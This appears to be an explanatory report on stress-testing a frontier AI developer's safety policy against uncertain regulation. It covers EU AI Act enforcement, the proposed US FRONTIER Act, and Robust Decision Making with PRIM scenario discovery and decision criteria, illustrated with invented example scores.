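The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for information.

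The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let evaluators ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, with any level of access that the company's own employees have. A company that receives preliminary findings gets at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a provisional finding that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

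By early December the Commission had used the mildest of these powers. Stanciuc reported that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The same statute can therefore lead to anything from a request for information to a sales ban without being amended, and a developer cannot tell from the text alone which to expect.

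Penalties in the American bill have a similar spread. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

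The amount of notice developers would get varies just as much. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. Very large developers would then have another year from the day the first suitable verifier got its licence, so the adequacy assessments would probably not begin before the second half of 2028. The bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders.

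In the earlier example, the developer needed nine months to arrange outside tests. A year's notice would be plenty, but if an order took effect on delivery, it would be too late to start planning when the order arrived. A developer that had modelled "the law's notice period" as a single number would have missed this difference.

### Whether duties conflict

Requirements from different governments usually add to one another rather than conflict. A company that must publish a framework in California and hire an auditor in Illinois has more work, but it can do both. Similar definitions make it easier to comply with several laws at once. SB 53, as quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, defines catastrophic risk by injuries to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures.

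The bill's supporters nevertheless warn of fragmentation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork. The three frontier laws passed so far hardly form a patchwork, because each mainly adds to the others. Fragmentation is a more plausible concern for the many bills still to come.

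Two legal requirements truly conflict when a company cannot obey one without disobeying the other. Logging could create such a conflict. The European Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission's evaluators do with a model, but many security teams would want to log every use of the weights. If a developer had promised such logging in its published framework, and American law required it to comply with that framework, obeying the Commission would mean breaking American law. A developer could avoid the problem by writing an exception for official evaluations into its framework now.

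Emergency powers could also conflict. The Commission might demand access to a model for evaluation just after the Commerce Department had suspended all use of it. American orders could make exceptions for particular people and purposes, so officials on the two sides could resolve this by talking to each other. Both cases are hypothetical, but they follow from powers that governments already have or that a bill would give them, and a few hours of reading is enough to find them.

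### How predictable the law has been

Forecasters had a mixed record of predicting regulation in three episodes from the past year. If their record were good, a developer could skip much of this work.

The first is the delay to the EU AI Act's special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or lenders use to assess credit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November, proposed to postpone them. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, observers expected the EU's legislators to agree in late April, but a dispute over product rules held them up. Some commentators concluded that the plan was failing. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor that tracks the legislation, had told its readers for months that the talks were deadlocked and collapsing, and had to publish a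 correction when negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

The final text, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the old deadline. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. A company that had relied on the delay was right, but in early summer it had no legal assurance that the delay would happen.

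A frontier developer that correctly predicted that Europe would postpone the AI Act, and relaxed its preparations, would also have been unprepared for the part that concerned it most. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the National Law Review warned companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe.

The second episode is a forecast that proved correct. In December 2025 the consultancy Capstone (2025) wrote that it did not expect federal AI regulation in 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported in November that the Republican-led Congress had largely concentrated on promoting AI and had declined to pass restrictions. The executive branch did start federal reviews of new frontier models, but they were voluntary. A forecast that a legislature will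 do nothing for a year is usually right, and this one did not help developers predict what would happen in Illinois or Brussels.

The third is the congressional election of November 2026. *US midterm election preview*, by the asset manager Invesco, predicted that the Republicans would lose the House of Representatives but probably keep the Senate. By 9 October, a Democratic victory in both chambers looked increasingly likely to Hashim and Irwin. The Democrats won both, and by more than almost anyone had predicted, according to Hashim. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a mid-November note by the law firm WilmerHale, gave them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few still unassigned.

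Three episodes are too few to judge any forecaster's accuracy, and they are not a random sample. They do suggest that short-range forecasts are more accurate than long-range ones, and that the broad direction of a change is easier to predict than its date or scope. But the date and scope determine what a developer must have ready. A month's warning that control of the Senate would change was of little use to a company that needed nine months to arrange outside tests.

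### A strong law in early 2027?

The same difficulty now applies to the coming Congress. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to set demanding safety standards, require the most powerful models to pass tests and win approval, and displace less state law. He argued that large majorities reduce the need to compromise. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and by the mid-November count the Democrats would need five Republican senators to get there. Hashim expected Republicans to be more willing to defy the president after their defeat. Industry-funded campaign groups had also done badly, which should make members less afraid of them. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, has since argued that her party cannot wait until 2028 to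 deliver.

Then the bill would go to President Trump. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants to keep regulation light. Revell (2026) makes the same point about the veto in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the same count, and with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate, which are much harder to find than five senators.

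Hashim does not overlook the veto. He thinks that Trump, who hates losing, may replace the advisers he blames for the defeat, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they want to stay on good terms with Congress. These could lead the president to sign something "unthinkable a year ago". Hashim also admits that nothing is certain with Trump. The disagreement therefore comes down largely to one man's future decision, about which there is very little data. The chance that a strong bill becomes law is

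$$P(\text{law}) = P(\text{Congress passes it}) \times P(\text{it survives the president} \mid \text{Congress passes it})$$

Neither writer gives numbers, so suppose that two of a developer's advisers both put the first term at 80 percent. One follows Hashim's reasoning and puts the second term at 60 percent, while the other finds the veto argument more convincing and puts it at 20 percent. Multiplying the terms gives a 48 percent chance of a strong law for the first adviser and 16 percent for the second. The audit programme in the earlier example was worth funding if the chance of a law requiring audits was above 25 percent. If this bill were the only likely source of such a law, the first adviser would recommend funding the programme and the second would not, even though they disagree only about the president.

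The veto also affects what a law would contain. Londono sees an opportunity for a light law that both Congress and the president can accept. A developer should therefore consider at least the possibilities of a strong law, a light law, and no law in 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, adds that a federal standard might come without ending the patchwork of state laws.

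Some changes do not depend on the president. WilmerHale expects the new congressional majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how frontier developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The states can pass their own laws, and the European Commission can open investigations. Closer scrutiny of developers' safety practices is probably the safest prediction about 2027, because any of these bodies could bring it about.

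### The ranges

The map below is based on the evidence. Enforcement has two rows because strictness and notice can vary independently, and liability has its own row because courts can impose it even where there is no regulator.

| Dimension | Plausible range | Evidence for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | From almost nobody to federal, state and European regulators together | Low: the December 2025 order against state laws, and the EU's willingness to postpone duties. High: three state laws, the EU's new powers, and the role of state attorneys general in the FRONTIER Act |
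| What the rules require | From a published framework to approval before release | Low: SB 53. High: Hashim's forecast |
| Liability | From ordinary negligence to strict liability | Low: general state laws, which the FRONTIER Act would preserve. High: Hashim's suggestion |
| Training and internal use | From released models only to suspension of a training run and its successors | Low: a broad reading of the EU's research exemption. High: emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
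| Strictness | From requests for information to a sales ban or fines of $10 million a day | Low: the Commission's position in December 2026. High: its interim measures, and the FRONTIER Act |
| Notice | From none to about 18 months, with postponement possible days before a deadline | Low: interim measures and emergency orders. High: the FRONTIER Act's timetable for verifiers, and the EU's late delay |
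| Conflict | From shared definitions to orders that a company cannot obey together | Low: matching figures in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. High: the hypothetical clashes over logging and suspension |

With seven rows and three settings in each, the table produces $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. Many make no sense and can be removed, but far more than four will remain. The four futures in the example are convenient reference points among them.

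Some limits are better supported than others. Several rest on laws in force, others on the text of a bill, and the upper limits for approval and liability on one journalist's expectations. Those upper limits still belong in the map, because leaving them out would amount to a confident prediction that Congress will not go that far. An analyst should mark them as weakly supported so that a board can see how much of any result depends on them.

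Ranges that are too narrow are the more dangerous mistake, because a policy can pass every test if the future that would break it is missing. A team that drew its map from previews like Invesco's and assumed a Republican Senate throughout might well have left out strict federal testing. The Forecast policy, which relies on a light federal standard, would then have looked safe in every future where Congress acted. The board would have been told that the policy was stress-tested, although it still relied on the old forecast.

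A developer that needs nine months to prepare for a new law is never late in any run if the team assumes that the law will always give between nine and 24 months' notice. But the EU's interim measures already allow a notice period of zero, which would make the developer nine months late.

Choosing the limits still requires forecasting, because calling a future implausible is a judgement about probability, but this judgement is easier than agreeing on a figure. Two advisers who put the chance of a strong law at 16 and 48 percent will both agree that it belongs on the map. A workable rule is to include anything that a government has enacted, legislators have formally proposed or a regulator already has the power to do, and then to go somewhat further, since the next bill may be stricter than the last.

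A range can also be too wide. If the map included a worldwide ban on training, all four policies would do about equally badly under it, so including it would not help anyone choose between them. Still, too wide a range mostly wastes effort, whereas too narrow a range can leave a failure unnoticed until it happens.

A missing dimension is worse still, because adjusting the others cannot make up for it. On the day of the midterms, voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. As Hashim reports, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of planned American data-centre expansion. None of the seven rows covers such restrictions. The developer could comply with every safety law on the map and still lack the computing power to run the evaluations and monitoring that it promised in its policy, so it should probably add an eighth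 row for limits on computing power.

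## Stress-testing a policy and finding where it fails

A map with seven or eight dimensions yields thousands of combinations, too many to think through one at a time. RDM analysts have a computer run each candidate policy through a large sample of them, then look for what the failures have in common. They want a short description of the conditions under which a policy fails, because a table of four thousand results is of little use to a board. A board can respond to a warning that a testing law that gives little notice would delay its next release.

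### The procedure

Once the people involved have filled in the XLRM table, the analysis runs in a loop:

1. Draw a sample of futures from the map. Each future is a row in a table, with one value for every uncertainty, such as six months' notice.
2. Run every policy through every future, using a model that turns the two into a result on each measure.
3. Mark each result as a success or a failure, using limits that the decision-makers chose beforehand.
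4. Search the failures for conditions they share.
5. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, add new futures that might break the changed version, and start again.

Analysts usually spread the sample evenly across the ranges. A common technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are futures and draws one value from each slice. Extreme values are then sampled as often as familiar ones, and analysts don't have to judge which are likely.

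Suppose the developer in the example tests its four candidate policies in 1,000 sampled futures, which gives 4,000 results. The Forecast policy, which relies on a light federal standard, takes only two rules to simulate. First, the developer starts arranging outside tests when a law requires them, so a finished AI model has to wait if the law gives less notice than the developer needs. Second, the developer keeps an expensive safeguard, such as close monitoring of how its staff use an AI model, only while a law requires it or its main rivals have it too.

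In the sample, notice ranges from zero to 18 months, and preparation takes seven to eleven months, depending on how busy the outside testers are. The other inputs include whether the law requires tests before release, when the next model will be ready, whether legislatures repeal existing duties, and what rivals do. The board counts a policy as failing in a future if a release is more than a month late or the safeguard lapses. With these invented numbers, Forecast fails in 250 of the 1,000 futures, 203 times because a release is late and 47 times because the safeguard lapses.

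### Why the model does not predict

Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU* (decision making under deep uncertainty), describe a single run as a what-if experiment that shows how the world would behave if its assumptions were correct. A lawyer who thinks four months' notice is absurdly short can accept that it would delay a release without changing her mind about the law.

Comparing many such runs shows more than any single run can, including whether a policy's failures depend on the notice period, on rivals or on something nobody had worried about. Kwakkel and Haasnoot argue for using computers here because people reason poorly about complex systems, and in particular tend to ignore feedback and fail to allow for time delays. Even the small example contains a possible feedback, since if the company drops its safeguard because its rivals dropped theirs, the rivals have one less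 reason to bring theirs back.

### Searching for the pattern

Scenario discovery is a statistical search for the conditions that distinguish the futures in which a policy fails from the rest. Those conditions become the scenario. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define such scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which proposed policies miss their goals. In ordinary scenario planning, by contrast, people first write a few stories about the future and then ask how a plan would do in each.

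Analysts mostly borrow older algorithms for the search, and no known algorithm was designed specifically for it, according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025). Studies have generally found one of these older algorithms, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), more useful for policy analysis. PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range, and keeps the cut that most raises the share of failures among the futures left in the box. Then it repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut removes few futures, often 5 or 10 percent of those remaining, so one bad cut does little damage. With a yes-or-no input, PRIM can't cut a thin slice and can only remove all the futures with one of the answers.

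Two numbers describe any box that the search produces:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all futures inside the box}}$$

A box with low coverage misses many of the failures, and one with low density includes many futures in which the policy does well. The starting box always has 100 percent coverage, and its density is the overall failure rate.

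For the Forecast policy, the search passes through these boxes:

| Conditions | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all futures) | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 25% |
| The law requires tests before release | 480 | 203 | 81.2% | 42% |
| The same, with less than nine months' notice | 240 | 200 | 80% | 83% |
| The same, with less than four and a half months' notice | 120 | 114 | 45.6% | 95% |

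PRIM takes six or seven cuts of 10 percent to get from the second row to the third. Those cuts remove 240 futures with long notice periods, only three of which are failures, so density nearly doubles while coverage barely changes. After that, each cut removes failures as well as successes. The last row has the highest density, but it leaves out more than half of the failures.

### Choosing a box

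The analysts, not PRIM, choose which of these boxes to use, and they should base that choice on what the company will do with the answer.

The 240-future box suits a team looking for weaknesses to repair. In 40 of those futures Forecast does not fail, either because preparation happens to go quickly or because the company has no new model to release until the tests are done. If the repair takes few resources, it is worth preparing unnecessarily in those 40 futures to deal with the failures in the other 200.

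The 120-future box is better for an expensive step such as postponing a product launch, because the company would rarely take it unnecessarily. But a board that saw only this box could easily conclude that five or six months' notice is safe, when Forecast still fails in 86 of 120 futures with between four and a half and nine months' notice. A sensible analyst would show the directors both boxes and tell them how often Forecast fails between the two.

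The EMA Workbench software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies PRIM to 882 model runs from a 2010 energy study by Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert, including 89 marked as cases of interest. The densest box contained 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, but it took six conditions to describe and missed about half of the cases. A looser box with four conditions contained 87 runs. It captured 67 of the 89 cases, a coverage of 75 percent, and those cases made up 77 percent of its runs, which is its density.

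The tutorial then repeats the search on ten resamples of the data to check whether the four conditions are accidents of the sample. Three of the conditions appear every time and the fourth appears nine times. The fourth also fails a test of statistical significance, so the tutorial drops it. This adds eight runs to the box, only one of them a case of interest, and lowers density to 72 percent, but it leaves the analysts one fewer condition to explain. PRIM finds no second box that meets their threshold for the remaining 21 cases, so nearly a quarter of the cases of interest have no simple description.

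The main alternative to PRIM, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), divides the whole space of futures into regions that do not overlap. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density. On the energy data, though, it split the 89 cases among five regions, the largest containing 54, so a board would have to remember several sets of conditions instead of one.

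### Density is not a probability

The 83 percent is the share of the team's sampled futures in which Forecast fails, among those where a testing law comes with less than nine months' notice. It is not the probability that Forecast will fail under such a law, because the team spread the notice periods evenly between zero and nine months, and actual laws may not be spread that way. Forecast fails in about half of the sampled futures with eight months' notice and in about 95 percent of those with two months' notice. If most short-notice laws gave eight months, the failure rate would be closer to half than to 83 percent.

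The overall failure rate also depends on how the team built the sample. It contains 480 futures with a testing law because the team included roughly equal numbers of futures with and without one. Nobody at the company has to believe that the chance of such a law is 48 percent, or that Forecast has a one-in-four chance of failing.

To turn these shares into probabilities, someone would have to weight each future by its likelihood, which requires the forecast that the lawyers and lobbyists could not agree on. But the box narrows the question to whether a testing law is coming and how much notice it would give.

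Evidence can help judge whether the specific conditions that make a policy fail are plausible. Planners on the Colorado River ran their water system through 23,508 futures. They found that supply to the lower states became vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record contained such conditions, so they were hard to dismiss as far-fetched. An AI developer can similarly check its test conditions against current rules. The European Commission's interim measures can already take effect without notice, so the shortest notice periods in the developer's tests have a real basis.

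### Redesigning and testing again

In the box's example, Forecast fails when preparation takes longer than notice, so one remedy is to shorten preparation. Suppose the developer pays an auditing firm a retainer, which cuts preparation to between two and four months. In the same 1,000 futures, delay failures fall from 203 to about 51, all of which involve less than three months' notice. Adding a safety floor would remove the 47 lapses as well. These changes cost money in every future, including the 520 in which no law requires the tests.

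The revised policy now depends on the regulator accepting the auditor's work. Under the FRONTIER Act, only licensed verifiers could carry out the adequacy assessments, and a testing law might contain a similar rule. The team should therefore add another uncertainty to the map, whether the firm on retainer gets a licence. If the firm doesn't get one in half of the futures, and preparation then takes as long as it did without the retainer, delay failures rise again, to about 127. The retainer still helps, but much less than the first test suggested. The company could retain two firms, or choose one with a good chance of getting a licence.

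Another round might address futures in which the company gets almost no notice. A retainer can't help there, so the company would need to have run the tests before any law required them. By that point the policy looks less like Forecast and more like Core plus modules. RDM often produces a final policy that wasn't on the original list.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

The study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies from the earlier XLRM example also shows the procedure in use. Standard economic theory favours a tax on emissions, because subsidies waste money unless a market failure is holding back the new technology. *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) examines under what conditions a government should nevertheless add a subsidy to the tax.

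A firm in the simulation does not know how well a new energy technology will work for it, but it can ask firms that have already used it. The technology may also become cheaper as more firms adopt it. Early adopters therefore help later ones without being paid for it, which might make a subsidy worthwhile.

Robalino and Lempert took a range for each of the model's thirty inputs from earlier research and kept only combinations that reproduced past trends in the economy and the energy market. They then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. Although all of these futures matched the history from 1950 to 2000, their projected emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

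The policies could change over time. The tax rose every year, but never faster than the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and it fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology reached a large enough market share, or if it was still below a minimum share after a set number of years.

Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone both performed worse throughout than the tax, with or without a subsidy. Scenario discovery algorithms did not yet exist, so the researchers found the five inputs most closely correlated with emissions and plotted the results for each of the ten possible pairs. They measured regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given future. The tax alone did slightly better than the combination where early adopters helped others little or climate damage was low. Elsewhere, it fell far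 short of the combination.

The combination became the better choice once policymakers saw at least about a one-in-three chance that these benefits to later adopters were important. People who put the chance at 40 percent and at 90 percent could therefore support the same policy. The analysis used probabilities only at the end, after the model had shown which one mattered and roughly what threshold it had to pass.

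The plots covered only a few of the thirty inputs. As a final test, the team had a computer search the others for a plausible future that would contradict the conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

### How far the method has reached AI

Nobody appears to have published a completed RDM analysis of a frontier developer's safety policy, and work that brings RDM or similar simulation to AI governance consists mostly of proposals. Ziosi and colleagues write that the application of established approaches, such as risk management and system safety engineering, to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited".

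*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closest to a developer's problem. Mengesha argues that companies' policies control a single organisation's releases well but adapt poorly to events outside it. He recommends RDM as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, but he doesn't run a simulation. His own proposal is a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a shared set of scenarios, stating what would make them act and what they would then do.

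Such a registry could considerably improve a stress test. A developer now has to guess how its rivals would respond to a new law or a serious accident, and the filings would replace some of that guesswork. Getting companies to file anything informative would be difficult because, as Mengesha acknowledges, ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He suggests incentives such as access to public computing resources, or bonds that a company would forfeit if it did not act as promised.

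*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) makes a broader case for simulation. It observes that people currently design AI governance frameworks without systematically simulating how others will adapt to them, and advises treating any simulation results as hypotheses to test. Its evidence comes from a model of education in which redesigning the curriculum made other interventions more effective. AI rules may interact similarly, but the education model cannot show that they do.

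*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) goes beyond a proposal by simulating sets of AI policies, though it does not use the RDM procedure. It uses generative AI for work that would otherwise be too expensive at that scale.

At least one completed RDM study is about AI. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of government incentives for and against automation in thousands of simulated futures. It distinguishes automation that displaces workers from automation that improves processes machines already carry out. All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged the second kind. Whether a government should also encourage the first depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help.

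Sytsma's study shows that analysts can apply the method to an AI question on which experts disagree widely. It provides little evidence that the method would work for safety policies, because he could build on economic theories of growth and automation, and no comparable theories exist of how legislatures act. In his summary, he describes robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios. Like density, this figure is a share of the simulated futures, and it would be a probability in the everyday sense only if the sample matched the real odds.

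RDM is often hard to use because a realistic model of a river basin or an economy takes a long time to build. The example's two rules would fit in a spreadsheet, but a developer would need time to get its lawyers, engineers and sales staff to agree on what the rules should be.

### What the results depend on

A policy's overall failure rate depends partly on the ranges that analysts choose to sample. Suppose the developer's team allows for up to 36 months' notice of a law instead of 18, and spreads the same 480 testing laws over the longer range. Half as many of them now give less than nine months' notice. The number of futures in which Forecast fails drops from 250 to about 149, and the policy looks much safer. The density of the short-notice box stays at 83 percent, because the two rules still work the same way inside it. A board should therefore pay more attention to the conditions in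 which a policy fails than to its overall failure rate.

One advocate of these methods, in a discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, accepts the objection that the choice of futures is arbitrary, but points to research on selecting relevant scenarios and thinks that methods and judgement together can handle the problem. That seems right for futures that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the harder problem that nobody can yet conceive of all the relevant events in frontier AI. A counterexample search like the one in the tax study cannot help with this, because it only looks within the ranges that the analysts supplied.

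The results also depend on the limit that separates success from failure. If the board tolerated delays of up to three months, the 203 delay failures would fall to about 150, and the conditions that best described them would shift towards shorter notice. A single limit also hides how bad a failure is, because a release five weeks late counts the same as one ten months late. Analysts can repeat the search with several limits and check whether the same conditions keep appearing.

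A more serious problem is that the example counts two very different kinds of failure together. The 203 delays cost the company money, while the 47 lapses expose other people to danger. PRIM found the short-notice box first because delays are more common. If the team had stopped there, it would have bought a retainer, reported that it had dealt with most of the failures, and left all the dangerous futures unchanged. This is another form of the weighted-sum problem, and it has a similar remedy, which is to run a separate search for each measure, starting with risk.

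A separate search for the lapses would find a box with 100 percent coverage and density, in which no law requires the safeguard and the company's main rivals have dropped theirs. But the team wrote exactly this rule into the model, so finding it again would teach them nothing new. The short-notice box was also partly predictable, since a company that needs nine months will struggle with less. The search is more useful when a model has many inputs and it is unclear which ones matter, as in the tax study. With a very small model, much of the benefit comes from having to write the rules down, because a colleague can then ask whether the company really would drop a safeguard when its rivals did.

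Changing one equation can change the results of even a carefully built model. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert made climate damage depend on the carbon emitted each year. In the published study, it depends on the total that has built up in the atmosphere. They report in a footnote that the results of the earlier version were less favourable to combining the tax with a subsidy. Sampling more futures from either version would not have revealed this, because the two differed in an equation and not in the value of an input.

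Instead of writing rules, a developer could try having language models play the legislators, regulators and rivals. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPS-Bench* that researchers rarely score such simulations against what actually happened. In a review they cite, 15 of 35 studies that used generative agents rested on plausibility alone. Their benchmark uses 1,233 laws and other policy instruments to test whether a system can predict if a measure will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. To keep the answers out of the training data, they train only on measures from before 2024 and test on later ones.

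A model that the researchers had trained further on the historical record predicted help and harm most accurately. Splitting the task among separate AI agents, one for each group, did not improve on its accuracy, although the agents' exchanges showed how coalitions might form. A developer can use RDM without forecasting whether a bill will pass, but it needs to know how others respond to a law. Records of past responses are a better basis for modeling those responses than simulated conversations between senators, however convincing.

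If the record has too little evidence to settle a rule, the team can run the analysis with both versions. Suppose the lawyers expect a regulator to let a model go on sale during testing, and the engineers expect it to refuse. If the lawyers are right, a testing law causes no delay and the short-notice box disappears. So the retainer depends on what the regulator would allow, and the company can ask it directly.

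## When a robust policy beats one tuned to a forecast

A stress test can show a board where each policy fails, but the board still has to choose a policy. To do that, it must decide how far good results in some futures make up for bad results in others. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this, and the rules sometimes pick different policies.

The example's four policies and four futures are enough to compare them. Suppose the developer's board gives each policy a score from 0 to 100 in each future. The brackets show regret, the shortfall from the column's best score:

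| Policy | Light federal standard | Strict federal testing | Fragmented rules | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60 (30) | 10 (75) | 30 (40) | 70 (5) |
| Forecast | 90 (0) | 30 (55) | 40 (30) | 75 (0) |
| Strict uniform | 55 (35) | 85 (0) | 50 (20) | 40 (35) |
| Core plus modules | 75 (15) | 70 (15) | 70 (0) | 60 (15) |

These invented scores combine all five measures into a single number, which hides who is harmed. Minimum and Forecast do best in a rollback because the company saves the cost of the safeguards it drops, although the public is less safe.

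### Five criteria

A planner who trusts a set of probabilities can pick the policy with the highest expected value, as in the audit example. The other four criteria use $V(a,s)$, the score of policy $a$ in future $s$, directly.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. It judges each policy by its worst score and picks the policy whose worst score is highest:

$$\max_a\, \min_s V(a,s)$$

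Core plus modules wins because its lowest score is 60, compared with 40 for Strict uniform, 30 for Forecast and 10 for Minimum. The rule is extremely cautious. It would rank a policy that scored 61 in every future above one that scored 60 in one future and 100 in the other three.

Leonard Savage's rule looks at regret instead. It finds the largest regret each policy could cause and picks the policy for which that figure is smallest:

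$$R(a,s) = \max_{a'} V(a',s) - V(a,s) \qquad\qquad \min_a\, \max_s R(a,s)$$

Core plus modules again does best, with a maximum regret of 15, compared with 35 for Strict uniform, 55 for Forecast and 75 for Minimum. But the two rules can easily give different results. If the board added a worldwide ban on training, under which every policy scored 5, all four would have the same worst score and would tie under Wald's rule. Core plus modules would still be best under Savage's rule, because every policy would have zero regret under the ban and the maximum regrets would not change.

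A rule usually credited to Pierre-Simon Laplace treats all $n$ futures as equally likely and picks the highest average:

$$\max_a\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_s V(a,s)$$

The domain criterion counts the futures in which a policy is good enough, meaning that its regret does not exceed some tolerance $\tau$:

$$\max_a\, \#\{s : R(a,s) \le \tau\}$$

RDM's definition of a robust policy is close to this one. *Making Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, makes the same comparison and traces domain criteria to a 1983 paper by Schneller and Sphicas.

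| Policy | Worst score | Maximum regret | Average score | Futures in which it is best | Futures with regret of 20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | 75 | 42.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast | 30 | 55 | 58.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Strict uniform | 40 | 35 | 57.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Core plus modules | 60 | 15 | 68.75 | 1 | 4 |

The last two columns apply the same criterion with different tolerances and produce different winners. Forecast scores highest in two of the four futures, more than any other policy, but only Core plus modules keeps its regret at or below 20 in all four. The winner changes when the tolerance reaches 15 points, so a board that uses this criterion has to decide how large a shortfall it could accept.

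### How likely the forecast has to be

Expected value can favour either policy, depending on the chance of a light federal standard. Call that chance $p$, and split the remaining probability equally among the other three futures. Forecast then has an expected score of

$$90p + \frac{30+40+75}{3}(1-p)$$

and Core plus modules has

$$75p + \frac{70+70+60}{3}(1-p)$$

Forecast gains 15 points if the light standard arrives and loses an average of 18⅓ if it does not. If p is the probability of the light standard, Forecast comes out ahead when $15p > 18\tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)$, or when p is more than 55 percent.

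The table may understate the burden of flexibility. A developer with a core and local modules has to maintain several versions of its procedures and train staff to use them. If that takes another 10 points off Core plus modules in every future, Forecast beats it by 25 points when the forecast is right and trails it by only 8⅓ points on average when the forecast is wrong, so the break-even falls to 25 percent. Each extra point deducted lowers the break-even by three percentage points. If the extra deduction exceeds about 11 points, either Forecast or Strict uniform beats Core plus modules at every value of $p$ with this split of probabilities.

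The equal split matters too. Without it, Forecast is the better choice when

$$15\,(p_{\text{light}} + p_{\text{rollback}}) > 40\,p_{\text{strict}} + 30\,p_{\text{fragmented}}$$

A rollback favours Forecast just as much as a light standard does, so the board mainly needs to know how likely strict testing or fragmented rules are. If those two are equally likely, Forecast is the better policy when their combined chance is below 30 percent. With the extra 10 points of cost, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

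Two advisers in an earlier example put the chance that the president would sign a strong federal law at 48 and 16 percent. If such a law amounts to strict federal testing, the first adviser should prefer Core plus modules even if fragmented rules are impossible. The second should prefer it if the chance of fragmented rules is above about 14 percent. Three states and the European Union already impose different duties, so a chance below 14 percent would be hard to defend. The advisers can therefore agree on the policy without agreeing on what the president will do. If flexibility carries the extra 10-point penalty, the second adviser should prefer Core plus modules only if the chance of fragmented rules is at least 36 percent, and the two might then disagree about the policy.

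### Adding a safety floor

A safety floor adds a condition to this trade-off, because its safeguards must hold in every future:

$$\max_a \sum_s p(s)\,V(a,s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{safeguards}(a,s) \ge \text{floor, for every } s$$

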